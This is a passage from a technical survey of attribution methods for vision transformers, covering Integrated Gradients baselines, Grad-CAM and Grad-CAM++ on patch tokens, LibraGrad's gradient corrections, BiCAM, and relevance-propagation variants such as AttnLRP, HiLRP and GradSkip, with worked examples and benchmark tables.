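$$\text{SG}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y_c(x+\epsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}$$

None of these maps deals with saturation. Suppose a network's evidence for a pelican rises with the visible length of the bill, $x$, but stops rising at 1, so that $y = \min(x, 1)$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and both saliency and Input×Gradient give the bill no credit, although without it the output would fall from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image:

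$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y_c\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the bill a score of 1. The scores always satisfy completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = y_c(x) - y_c(x')$$

In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over steps. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), for example, uses 50 to 300 steps. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) notes that with one step and a baseline of zeros, the formula reduces to the simple gradient method.

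Nishankar and colleagues checked how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the labeled object's bounding box. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it did so for 82% of images with saliency, 86% with Input×Gradient, 92% with Integrated Gradients and 97% with SmoothGrad. On ViT-B/16, the figures were 65%, 64%, 64% and 85%, while a random pixel would fall inside the box about 61% of the time. The ViT's lower figures are partly due to the gradients themselves, though the ViT may also rely more on the background.

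### Choosing a baseline and a path

The usual baseline for Integrated Gradients is a black image. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. A pixel that matches the baseline has zero distance, so its score is also zero. With a black baseline, the black feathers on a white pelican's wings score zero however much the model relies on them, and with a white baseline the white feathers would.

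The color that an all-zero input represents depends on preprocessing. Many pipelines, including that of Nishankar and colleagues, subtract ImageNet's average color before the image enters the network, so an all-zero input represents a brownish gray.

*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues that no image is neutral for every purpose, and that black, white, blurred and random baselines often give inconsistent maps. Expected Gradients averages the result over several baselines, and the paper's method weights its baselines unequally. Averaging makes a map less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but it also makes the map's meaning less definite, because the map combines comparisons with baselines that represent absence in different ways.

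The path from the baseline to the image is also a choice. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that a straight path introduces fine texture and noise as early as the main shapes, causing erratic gradients that build up in the final map. Their path introduces the image's dominant structure first. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.342 on a measure based on adding and removing pixels, up from 0.159, and took about 16% more computing time. They tested only convolutional networks, so the gain may not carry over to ViTs. They also note that completeness holds for both paths, so it doesn't show which map is more faithful.

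### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

To apply Grad-CAM to a ViT, one drops the class token and arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, so that each of the 768 entries of a token plays the part of one channel in a convolutional network. Let $A_j^k$ be entry $k$ of patch token $j$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of each channel over all patches and uses the result to weight the channels:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{j=1}^{196}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_j^k}, \qquad M_j = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{768}\alpha_k A_j^k\right)$$

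A channel gets a large positive weight if raising it across the image would raise the logit. The ReLU then removes patches with a negative total. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) enlarges the small grid by interpolation to draw the heatmap over the photograph.

The final patch tokens receive no gradient, so Nishankar and colleagues take the tokens from the layer normalization at the start of layer 12, where the class token can still attend to them.

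At this layer, if we ignore the gradient through the attention weights themselves, the gradient at patch $j$ within one head is the class token's attention to $j$ times a vector that is the same for every patch. Averaging the gradients over the patches replaces each attention weight with the mean weight, so Grad-CAM scores what each patch would contribute if it received average attention instead of the attention it actually received.

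The method still locates objects well on a plain ViT. On ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues found that the heatmap's peak fell inside the object's bounding box for 93% of images. By a stricter measure, 56% of the heatmap's total score lay inside the object's exact outline, compared with 18% for a random map and 31% for Input×Gradient.

On two EfficientViT models, which use linear attention, the peak fell inside the box for only 70% and 55% of images. The values in their final grids of features varied much less across the image than Swin's. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information so widely that the strongest cell no longer corresponds to the object. Swin and several other models have final grids of only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and the enlarged heatmap looks blocky.

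### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

Grad-CAM++ is a refinement meant to cover objects more completely. Instead of averaging the gradients of a channel equally, it gives each location its own weight, built from second and third derivatives:

$$\alpha_j^k = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 y_c}{(\partial A_j^k)^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 y_c}{(\partial A_j^k)^2} + \displaystyle\sum_b A_b^k\,\dfrac{\partial^3 y_c}{(\partial A_j^k)^3}}$$

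Like Grad-CAM, it assumes that the logit comes from an average over the grid, but in a ViT with a class token, the patches affect the logit through a softmax.

The weight becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero. Suppose the second derivative is 0.10. If the sum on the right is −0.19, the weight is 0.10 / 0.01 = 10. If the sum is −0.199, the weight is 100, and at −0.201 it is −100. A change in the image too small to see can therefore reverse the map. Nishankar and colleagues argue that global attention often brings the denominator close to zero, because every patch affects the logit through the same softmax and the terms in the sum differ in sign. When attention stays within small windows, fewer terms interact and the positive part of the denominator dominates.

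They measured stability by the largest change in the heatmap under three small random changes to the image, where lower is better. In a test on 100 images, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both had a median of 0.18 on Swin-B, which computes attention within windows. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM had a median of 0.24. Grad-CAM++ had a median of 2.03 and a worst case of 523, and it gave no usable map for 12 of the images. On MaxViT, which also attends across a global grid, Grad-CAM++ failed on 78 images.

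The evidence for tiny denominators is indirect, but a simple programming error is unlikely because both methods ran on the same code and differed only in this formula. The instability also affects where the map peaks. On ViT-B/16, the peak of Grad-CAM++ fell inside the bounding box for 49% of images, below the 61% expected from a random pixel.

### How products and divisions distort gradients

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, trace a more general problem with plain gradients in transformers to multiplication and division. They start from FullGrad, which extends Input×Gradient to the constants inside the network by adding the term $b\,\partial y_c/\partial b$ for each bias $b$. For example, in a single unit $\text{ReLU}(2x + 1)$ at $x = 3$, the input scores 3 × 2 = 6 and the bias scores 1 × 1 = 1, which add up to the output, 7. Mehri and colleagues prove that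 the scores add up to the output for any network that is linear around its input, including ordinary convolutional networks with ReLU.

Multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input breaks this property. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2). Input×Gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 to $x_1$ and 3 × 2 = 6 to $x_2$, so the scores sum to 12, twice the output. For $f = x_1/x_2$ at (6, 3), the output is 2 and the gradient is (1/3, −2/3). The scores are 2 and −2, which sum to zero.

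The Input×Gradient scores add up to the rate at which the output changes as all inputs grow in the same proportion. If two inputs both rise by 1%, their product rises by about 2% and their ratio doesn't change.

In a ViT, attention multiplies the weights $A$ by the values $v$, and both depend on the tokens. Input×Gradient therefore credits the same output along two paths, although the total is not exactly double because the softmax is nonlinear. GELU also multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on that input. At $x = 1$, GELU outputs 0.84, while Input×Gradient gives 1.08.

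Layer normalization divides a token's mean-centered entries by their standard deviation $\sigma$. Doubling every entry of the token doubles both the numerator and $\sigma$, so the output stays the same, and the Input×Gradient scores sum to almost zero. A plain ViT applies layer normalization right before the class weights, so the scores for the 768 entries of the class token entering that normalization nearly cancel, whatever the pelican logit is.

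Integrated Gradients is complete in theory, but the sum that approximates it can be inaccurate for models with layer normalization. The ratio $x_1/x_2$ is a simpler example of the problem. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (6, 3), it is 2 at every point except the start, where it is undefined. The evenly spaced steps miss the jump at zero, where all the change happens. Mehri and colleagues prove that for a layer normalization with a zero baseline, the approximation with any fixed number of steps approaches zero as the small constant $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

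The effect is less extreme in a whole ViT, because biases and position vectors keep its tokens away from zero even for a blank image. Still, for a large ViT on 100 images, the scores from Integrated Gradients with 50 steps missed their required total by 8.5 logits on average, and those from Input×Gradient missed it by 13.6.

### LibraGrad's corrections

LibraGrad leaves the prediction unchanged and alters only the backward pass, where it treats one factor in each product as a constant. Writing $[\cdot]_{\text{const}}$ for a quantity that keeps its value but passes back no gradient, the rules are

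$$\text{attention: } [A]_{\text{const}}\,v, \qquad \text{GELU: } x\,[\Phi(x)]_{\text{const}}, \qquad \text{layer normalization: } \frac{x-\mu}{[\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}]_{\text{const}}}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is GELU's gate. Some newer transformers multiply two parallel branches of the MLP, and there LibraGrad halves the gradient of each branch instead of dropping one. In the ratio example, holding the denominator constant gives scores of 2 and 0, which sum to the output. The rule for layer normalization is the same step that makes a single neuron's direct contribution to a logit computable, now applied in every layer. With all the rules in place, FullGrad's error in the total fell to 0.0 on all seven models tested.

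A drawback of the rule for attention is that it discards any credit for how attention was directed. For example, the water around the pelican might change the class token's query in layer 8, so that in layer 9 the class token attends to the bill instead of the sky. The bill's content then raises the logit, and LibraGrad credits the bill. It gives the water no credit for directing attention there, although the logit might have been much lower with a different background.

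Completeness doesn't determine whether this is the right choice. For $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), holding $x_1$ constant gives scores of (0, 6), holding $x_2$ constant gives (6, 0), and halving both gradients gives (3, 3). Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) also gives (3, 3) along a straight line, but (0, 6) along a path that raises $x_1$ before $x_2$. Each of these pairs sums to 6, as completeness requires. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 6, so the original scores of (6, 6) correctly describe the removal of one input at a time. They mislead only when someone adds them or compares them with scores from other parts of the network that were not doubled.

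In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) derive nearly the same rules in a different way. They write each layer as $L(x)\,x$, where the matrix $L(x)$ depends on the input $x$. The gradient of this product has one part that treats $L$ as fixed and another that measures how $L$ would change with $x$. They drop the second part because it reacts strongly to tiny changes in the image and because they want to explain the transformation the network actually applied.

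The remaining map still shows a grid pattern at the patch borders. DAVE reduces it by computing maps for 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotating each map back, and averaging them. On ViT-B/16, 79% of DAVE's heatmap fell inside the bounding box, compared with 55% for Input×Gradient and 59% for Integrated Gradients. An earlier method by Chefer and colleagues reached 81%, so DAVE's extra computation did not give it the best localization on this model by that measure.

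Holding factors constant also links gradients to relevance propagation, which passes a class score back layer by layer. *HiLRP* (2026) treats attention, GELU and layer normalization the same way and computes relevance as Input×Gradient. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends LibraGrad to score sparse features inside the network.

### LibraGrad in deletion tests

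Mehri and colleagues tested the maps by deletion on 1,000 ImageNet images. They removed patches from each image, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and recorded the percentage of images for which a ViT-B kept its original prediction. The deletion score is 100 minus that percentage, averaged over all stages of removal, so a higher score means the prediction changed sooner. They dropped the patches from the input sequence instead of painting them black, but the model still received incomplete images.

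FullGrad+ in the table below adds up Input×Gradient maps from every layer, along with the bias terms. Grad-CAM+ likewise combines maps from several layers.

| Method | Standard gradients | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 |
| Grad-CAM+ | 45.6 | 61.4 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| Input×Gradient | 34.4 | 38.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | – |
| Attention rollout | 35.4 | – |
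| Random order | 26.5 | – |

Integrated Gradients did only slightly better than Input×Gradient, which needs a small fraction of the computation. Correcting the gradients raised FullGrad+ by 19 points but Input×Gradient by only 4, so FullGrad+'s strong results depend on both the correction and combining many layers. The method that Chefer and colleagues designed for transformers clearly led with standard gradients but not with corrected ones. Mehri and colleagues conclude that transformers may not need specialized attribution methods once the gradients are corrected.

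In an ablation on another model, EVA2-S, FullGrad+ scored 71.7 with all its rules. It scored 49.9 without the rule for layer normalization, close to the 48.0 of standard gradients, and 65.2 without the rule for attention. Removing the rule for the activation function made almost no difference. Removing the rules for both attention and layer normalization gave 61.2, better than removing the layer normalization rule alone. The distortions these two rules correct may partly offset each other, since one inflates scores and the other cancels them.

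Mehri and colleagues call the improvement universal, but their own results include exceptions. On bone X-rays, for example, LibraGrad lowered the deletion score of Input×Gradient from 25.5 to 21.6. But it raised FullGrad+'s average ImageNet score from 40.6 to 64.2 across seven larger or newer models, so the main result does not depend on one network.

### Keeping the evidence against a class

Many of these maps lose their signs. Saliency takes absolute values, Grad-CAM clips negative totals to zero, and Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map before scoring it. Taking absolute values is worse than clipping, because it makes a patch that lowers the pelican logit look like evidence for a pelican.

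BiCAM, which Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, introduced, keeps the signs. In each head $h$ of layer $\ell$, let $g$ be the gradient of the class logit with respect to the class token's attention output, $v_j$ the value vector of patch $j$, and $a_j$ the class token's attention to that patch. The score of the patch is

$$M_j = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} a_j^{(\ell,h)}\,\big(v_j^{(\ell,h)}\cdot g^{(\ell,h)}\big)$$

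summed over the last two thirds of the layers. This is almost the same product of attention and gradient that Chefer and colleagues used, without their clipping and without tracing the scores back through earlier layers. In the earlier example with patches A and B, clipping left only B's score of 0.8, while BiCAM also keeps A's −0.6.

BiCAM's one change to the attention weights is to divide the scores inside the softmax by a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. In the same example, A's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.46 and B's rises from 0.2 to 0.27, so the patches score −0.46 and 1.07. The map therefore reflects a slightly more even attention pattern than the one the model used.

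In one photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for the elephant class is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for the zebra class reverses this. Su and Luo caution that a negative score means that the patch pushes the logit down under very small changes, which doesn't establish that the logit would rise if the zebra were removed.

BiCAM was compared on ViT-B/16 with rollout, AG-CAM (which combines attention with gradients), and the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues. The faithfulness score is the area under the prediction curve when the least important patches are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first.

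| Method | ImageNet | VOC, images with two classes | COCO, images with two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |
| AG-CAM | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |

BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM is larger on images with two classes, where an object of one class is an obvious source of evidence against the other. The negative parts of BiCAM's maps overlapped moderately with the other labeled objects on VOC (a ratio of shared to combined area of 0.26) and weakly on COCO (0.11). The positive parts overlapped more with the target object, with ratios of 0.37 on VOC and 0.30 on COCO.

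The settings favor localization over faithfulness. On VOC, a temperature of 3 would have raised the faithfulness score from 0.463 to 0.490 but reduced the overlap with the target from 0.37 to 0.21. Using all 12 layers would have raised faithfulness to 0.475 but also reduced the overlap.

Su and Luo also divided the total positive score by the total negative score and found that adversarial attacks, small changes to an image designed to cause a wrong prediction, increased this ratio. The size of the increase separated attacked from clean images with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they define the increase relative to the clean version of the same image, which someone trying to detect an attack would not normally have.

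## Relevance propagation from the class score back to the patches

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit of a chosen class and divides it among the units of the layer below. It then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and continues until it reaches the patches or pixels. A unit's share is its relevance. Every type of layer has its own rule for the division, and ideally no rule creates or loses relevance:

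$$\sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(L)} = y_c$$

This property is conservation, the layer-by-layer form of completeness. If the pelican logit is 10, the relevances in each layer add up to 10.

LRP dates from 2015, when image classifiers were mostly convolutional networks. Transformers add operations that the original rules handle badly, and most later work on LRP for ViTs consists of new rules for these operations.

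### The rule for a linear layer

Suppose a unit computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and has relevance $R_j$. The basic rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it contributed to $z_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

For example, suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and a bias of 1. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, so $z = 6 - 2 + 1 = 5$. If the unit's relevance is 10 and we ignore the small constant $\epsilon$, the first input receives 6/5 × 10 = 12, the second receives −4, and the bias receives the remaining 2. The bias is usually treated as an extra input fixed at 1, so its share counts as conserved even though it never reaches a patch.

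The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4.99, there is no bias, and the unit's relevance is 1. Without $\epsilon$, the inputs receive 500 and −499. These sum to 1, as conservation requires, but such large opposing values make the heatmap noisy. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, they shrink to 250 and −249.5, and half of the relevance is lost. In practice $\epsilon$ is far smaller, so it loses little relevance but also barely shrinks the large values caused by near-cancellation.

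For ViTs, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, recommend the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the unit's output. Writing $z_{ij}$ for the contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ and $z_{ij}^+$ for its positive part, the rule for a positive $z_j$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^+}\,R_j$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, the contributions 5 and −4.99 receive relevances of 4.96 and −3.96, which again sum to 1. The drawback is that the rule favors contributions with the same sign as the unit's output.

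Activation functions such as GELU need no division, because each output has only one input. The relevance passes through unchanged.

### Relevance combined with attention gradients

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) applied LRP to a transformer to find which attention heads mattered, and stopped the propagation at the heads. Chefer and colleagues carried it through the whole network in their 2020 method. To do this, they had to handle the additions to the residual stream and the matrix products inside attention, both of which combine two sets of activations.

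Additions conserve total relevance but can split it into large shares of opposite sign, which is the cancellation problem. If a token holds 1,000 and a layer adds −999, a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues also proved that matrix products double the total, a fault shared by Input×Gradient.

Their remedy for both problems is to rescale. Let $S$ be the relevance that arrives at the operation, and let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the totals that the basic rule would give to the inputs $u$ and $v$. Then

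$$\bar R^u = R^u\;\frac{S}{S_u}\;\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|}$$

and likewise for $v$. In a matrix product both totals equal $S$, so the formula halves them. In the addition, 1,000 and −999 become about 0.5 each. Both are now positive, although the second input lowered the result. The rescaling always puts each input's total between zero and $S$, so it cannot record that one branch as a whole worked against the class.

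The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Put a relevance of 1 on the chosen class and 0 on all others.
2. Pass it back through the network, using only positive contributions in linear layers and the rescaling above for additions and matrix products.
3. In each layer, take the relevance $R_\ell$ that arrives at the attention matrix, multiply it entry by entry by the gradient of the class output with respect to that matrix, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity: $\bar A_\ell = I + \text{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A_\ell \odot R_\ell)^+\big]$.
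4. Multiply these matrices across the layers, as in rollout, and read the class-token row.

The third step breaks strict conservation because multiplying by a gradient, clipping and adding the identity all change the total relevance. The finished map therefore does not add up to the logit or to 1. It shows only positive evidence, as does the simpler 2021 method, which uses the attention weights in place of $R_\ell$.

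On ViT-Base, Chefer and colleagues masked between 10% and 90% of each image's pixels and computed the area under the accuracy curve. When they masked the most relevant pixels first (lower is better), their method scored 17.0%, rollout 20.1% and the standard LRP rules 41.9%. When they masked the least relevant pixels first (higher is better), the scores were 54.2%, 53.1% and 43.5%. A version of their method that used only the last layer's matrix scored 18.0% and 52.4%, so the other eleven layers added little.

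### Holding attention constant

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treats Input×Gradient as a set of LRP rules and shows that conservation breaks in layer normalization and attention. In layer normalization, the scores nearly cancel, leaving only a share $\epsilon/(\sigma^2 + \epsilon)$ of the relevance, or about one millionth when the variance is 1 and the layer's small constant $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$. In attention, the error depends on how strongly the tokens' contents covary with their attention scores, so some heads get too much relevance and others too little. In a transformer for handwritten digits, the sum of the Input×Gradient scores was almost anticorrelated with the model's output.

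Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights and the normalization's divisor constant, as LibraGrad later did. An attention head then becomes a linear layer whose weights are the attention weights, so the basic rule applies. Other papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

On a movie-review dataset, the normalization rule helped more than the attention rule. Ali and colleagues added words back to an empty text in order of relevance and measured how quickly the correct prediction returned. Plain Input×Gradient scored 0.847. The attention rule raised this to 0.855, the normalization rule to 0.907, and both together to 0.908. On handwritten digits, the only images in the study, the score rose from 0.942 to 0.948.

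### AttnLRP's rules for softmax, products and normalization

CP-LRP sends all of a head's relevance through the value vectors, so, like LibraGrad, it assigns no relevance for determining where the head attends. Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to also pass relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys.

For a product of two activations, they give half of the relevance to each factor. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so nothing favors one over the other. With $O = Av$ as a head's output, an attention weight receives

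$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}\,v_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \epsilon}\,R(O_{jp})$$

and a value receives the same terms summed over $j$ instead of $p$. The 2 in the denominator removes the doubling that Chefer and colleagues had found. The same rule divides the relevance of an attention score between query and key.

The softmax needs more care. Let $x_i$ be the attention scores and $s_i$ the resulting weights. The derivative of $s_j$ with respect to $x_i$ is $s_j(\delta_{ij} - s_i)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Treating $x_i$ times this derivative as the score's contribution to $s_j$, and dividing in proportion as before, gives

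$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,s_j(\delta_{ij} - s_i)}{s_j}\,R(s_j) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

This rule does not pass all of the relevance back to the scores. If two patches both have a score of 1, each gets a weight of 0.5. If each weight has a relevance of 0.5, each score receives 1 × (0.5 − 0.5 × 1) = 0. That is reasonable, since raising both scores equally would not change the attention. Achtibat and colleagues compare the missing relevance to a bias. A softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ for every token, so part of its output does not come from the scores.

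Earlier variants forced the softmax to conserve relevance, which can make relevances extremely large. A score of exactly zero may receive relevance, and the next rule in the backward pass then divides that relevance by the score plus $\epsilon$, which is just $\epsilon$. In a language-model example, these variants produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

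For normalization, Achtibat and colleagues arrive at the same rule as Ali and colleagues. Approximating the division around the actual token would give almost all the relevance to a constant term, so they approximate it around zero, which removes that term and passes relevance through unchanged.

These rules alone give noisy maps on ViTs, though not on language models, so Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule in the ViT's convolutional and MLP layers. To measure faithfulness on ViT-B/16, they tracked the model's prediction while masking the least relevant parts first, and again while masking the most relevant parts first. A larger area between the two prediction curves means a more faithful map.

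| Method | Faithfulness on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP with the basic rule | 2.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.80 |
| Random order | 0.01 |

Nearly all of the improvement over CP-LRP comes from the γ-rule, which raised CP-LRP's score by 3.53. Propagating relevance through the attention weights added only 0.13 more, and Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping the softmax on standard ViTs when speed matters. They also note that $\gamma$ has to suit the model and dataset, so theory does not fix its value.

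The same backward pass gives every MLP neuron a relevance score, so it can also rank neurons by how much they contribute to a prediction. Achtibat and colleagues used this ranking to choose which neurons to switch off or amplify in a language model.

### HiLRP and its four operation types

AttnLRP covers the plain transformer layer. Swin also groups tokens into windows and merges neighboring tokens, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a ratio of sums. Writing new rules for each design is slow. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) avoids this by working on the computation graph, the record of individual operations that the software keeps for computing gradients. The method moves backward through this graph, and an operation generally passes relevance on once it has received all the relevance due to it.

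*HiLRP*, from September 2026, instead sorts the operations in a vision transformer into four types with one rule each.

| Operation | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections to queries, keys and values; patch merging | Divide by contribution, using the γ-rule |
| Product of two activations | Queries with keys; attention weights with values | Hold one factor constant |
| Normalization or gate | Softmax; layer normalization; the denominator in linear attention | Hold the divisor or gate constant |
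| Reindexing | Sorting into windows; shifting; splitting into heads | Return each relevance to its original position |

A chain of operations conserves relevance if each operation does, so a new architecture made from these four types needs no new derivation. For example, Swin's windowed attention moves tokens into windows, runs ordinary attention there and moves them back. Its patch merging concatenates four neighboring tokens, normalizes the result and applies a linear map. In EfficientViT, each output is a weighted sum of the values when the queries, keys and denominator are held constant.

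For attention, HiLRP follows CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights constant, rather than AttnLRP. Holding them constant kept 82% of the relevance, compared with 29% for AttnLRP's softmax rule. However, the softmax rule gave better localization on ViT-B, where AttnLRP scored 0.78 and HiLRP 0.70 in the Pointing Game, which measures how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the labeled object.

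### Broken maps that still find the object

*HiLRP* also tests AttnLRP on these newer networks without adding rules. Wherever a rule is missing, the software uses ordinary gradients, and a normalization layer without its rule cancels nearly all the relevance passing through it. For 100 images, the table gives the total relevance at the input as a fraction of the logit, where 1 is exact, and the Pointing Game score. PVT-v2 is a transformer that shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention.

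| Network | AttnLRP: sum | AttnLRP: Pointing Game | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: Pointing Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

On Swin-B the unmodified method triples the relevance, and on the other four networks the sum is zero. The heatmaps still peak on the object in at least 80% of images, because a map that sums to zero still has a highest point. Someone looking only at the pictures or the localization scores would not notice the failure. It can also happen by accident, because a widely used library of vision models defines its own normalization layers, and a rule written for the standard layers may not be applied to them. HiLRP's code therefore stops if any normalization runs without its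 rule.

On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP scored 0.97 in the Pointing Game, while Grad-CAM, the usual form of class activation mapping, scored 0.55. Conservation cannot explain most of that gap, since the broken AttnLRP maps scored 0.93 on the same network and SmoothGrad, which does not conserve relevance, scored 0.92. A better argument for HiLRP is its agreement with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an image segment over many orders in which segments can be added. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation with Shapley values was 0.42 for HiLRP, 0.32 for SmoothGrad and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-T, HiLRP and Grad-CAM were about equal, at 0.53 and 0.52.

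HiLRP's own conservation is also less complete than its term "conservation-valid" suggests. In a high-precision reference implementation, the rules conserve relevance between tokens almost perfectly. At the pixels, however, the sums in the table range from 13% of the logit, on EfficientViT-B1, to 77%, mainly because of the γ-rule in the patch embedding and the early convolutions. The paper reports this, and also that the choice of $\gamma$ affects localization on every network and conservation on EfficientViT-B2. It leaves MobileViT-v2, a convolutional hybrid, out of the conservation results because that network normalizes over the whole image, which none of the four rules handles well.

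Relevance propagation can start from any single number the model computes, not only a class logit. With CLIP, HiLRP starts from the similarity between an image and a caption and holds the caption fixed. In a photograph of a koala, the animal received more positive relevance with a matching caption than with a caption about a car, though this was only a demonstration on a few images.

### Gradient-skipping propagation and cost

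LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, while methods that mask parts of an image may need hundreds or thousands of forward passes. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, set out to match the faithfulness of masking at the cost of LRP. Their method, GradSkip, from July 2026, does not derive a rule for every operation. It moves relevance between patch tokens one layer at a time:

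$$R_{\ell-1} = \beta_\ell\,W_\ell^\top R_\ell + (1 - \beta_\ell)\,R_\ell$$

The matrix $W_\ell$ combines the heads' attention with the sizes of the tokens and their gradients. Heads count for more if they attend to tokens with large gradients and if their attention is concentrated on few tokens. To approximate the residual stream, the number $\beta_\ell$ sets how much relevance moves through attention and how much stays at the same token. GradSkip computes $\beta_\ell$ for each image by comparing the size of gradient times activation at the layer's output with its size at the input, whereas Rollout always uses one half.

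Buratti and colleagues compared GradSkip with ten other methods on ViT-Base. The table shows some of them, with the billions of arithmetic operations each method uses per map (GFLOPs). The faithfulness score is a measure of the prediction as pixels are added in order of relevance, minus the same measure as they are removed. MUTEX and RISE are masking methods.

| Method | GFLOPs | Faithfulness | Pointing Game |
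|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 69 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MUTEX | 1,003 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| RISE | 140,927 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 378 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| AttnLRP | 67 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| CP-LRP | 67 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

GradSkip needs about one-fourteenth as much computation as MUTEX, but no less than AttnLRP or CP-LRP. Its small lead in faithfulness depends on tuning. It weights each head by an equal mix of the gradient measure and the concentration measure. A split of one quarter and three quarters lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.39 or 0.42, depending on which measure gets the larger share, and both are below MUTEX's score. Buratti and colleagues chose the mix on ImageNet's validation images, from which they also drew their test images, although they tuned the competing methods too.

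AttnLRP's poor result here is hard to reconcile with its clear lead in the tests by Achtibat and colleagues, or with the Pointing Game score of 0.78 that *HiLRP* reports for it on the same type of model. The images and masking procedures differed. The setting of $\gamma$ could also account for much of the gap, since CP-LRP's score fell by more than half without the γ-rule.

GradSkip also keeps its total constant, but that total is 1 for every image and class, so it does not depend on the logit. The map has no negative scores because GradSkip starts from absolute values.

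### Many maps with the same sum

When the relevance scores add up to the logit, they can be read in the logit's units. A patch with a relevance of 2 then accounts for a fifth of a pelican logit of 10, at least by the method's own rules. Checking the sum is also an easy test for broken maps like those in the AttnLRP columns above, but it cannot show whether the relevance went to the right patches. For example, dividing a logit of 9.8 equally among 196 patches gives each 0.05 and conserves the total, whatever the image shows.

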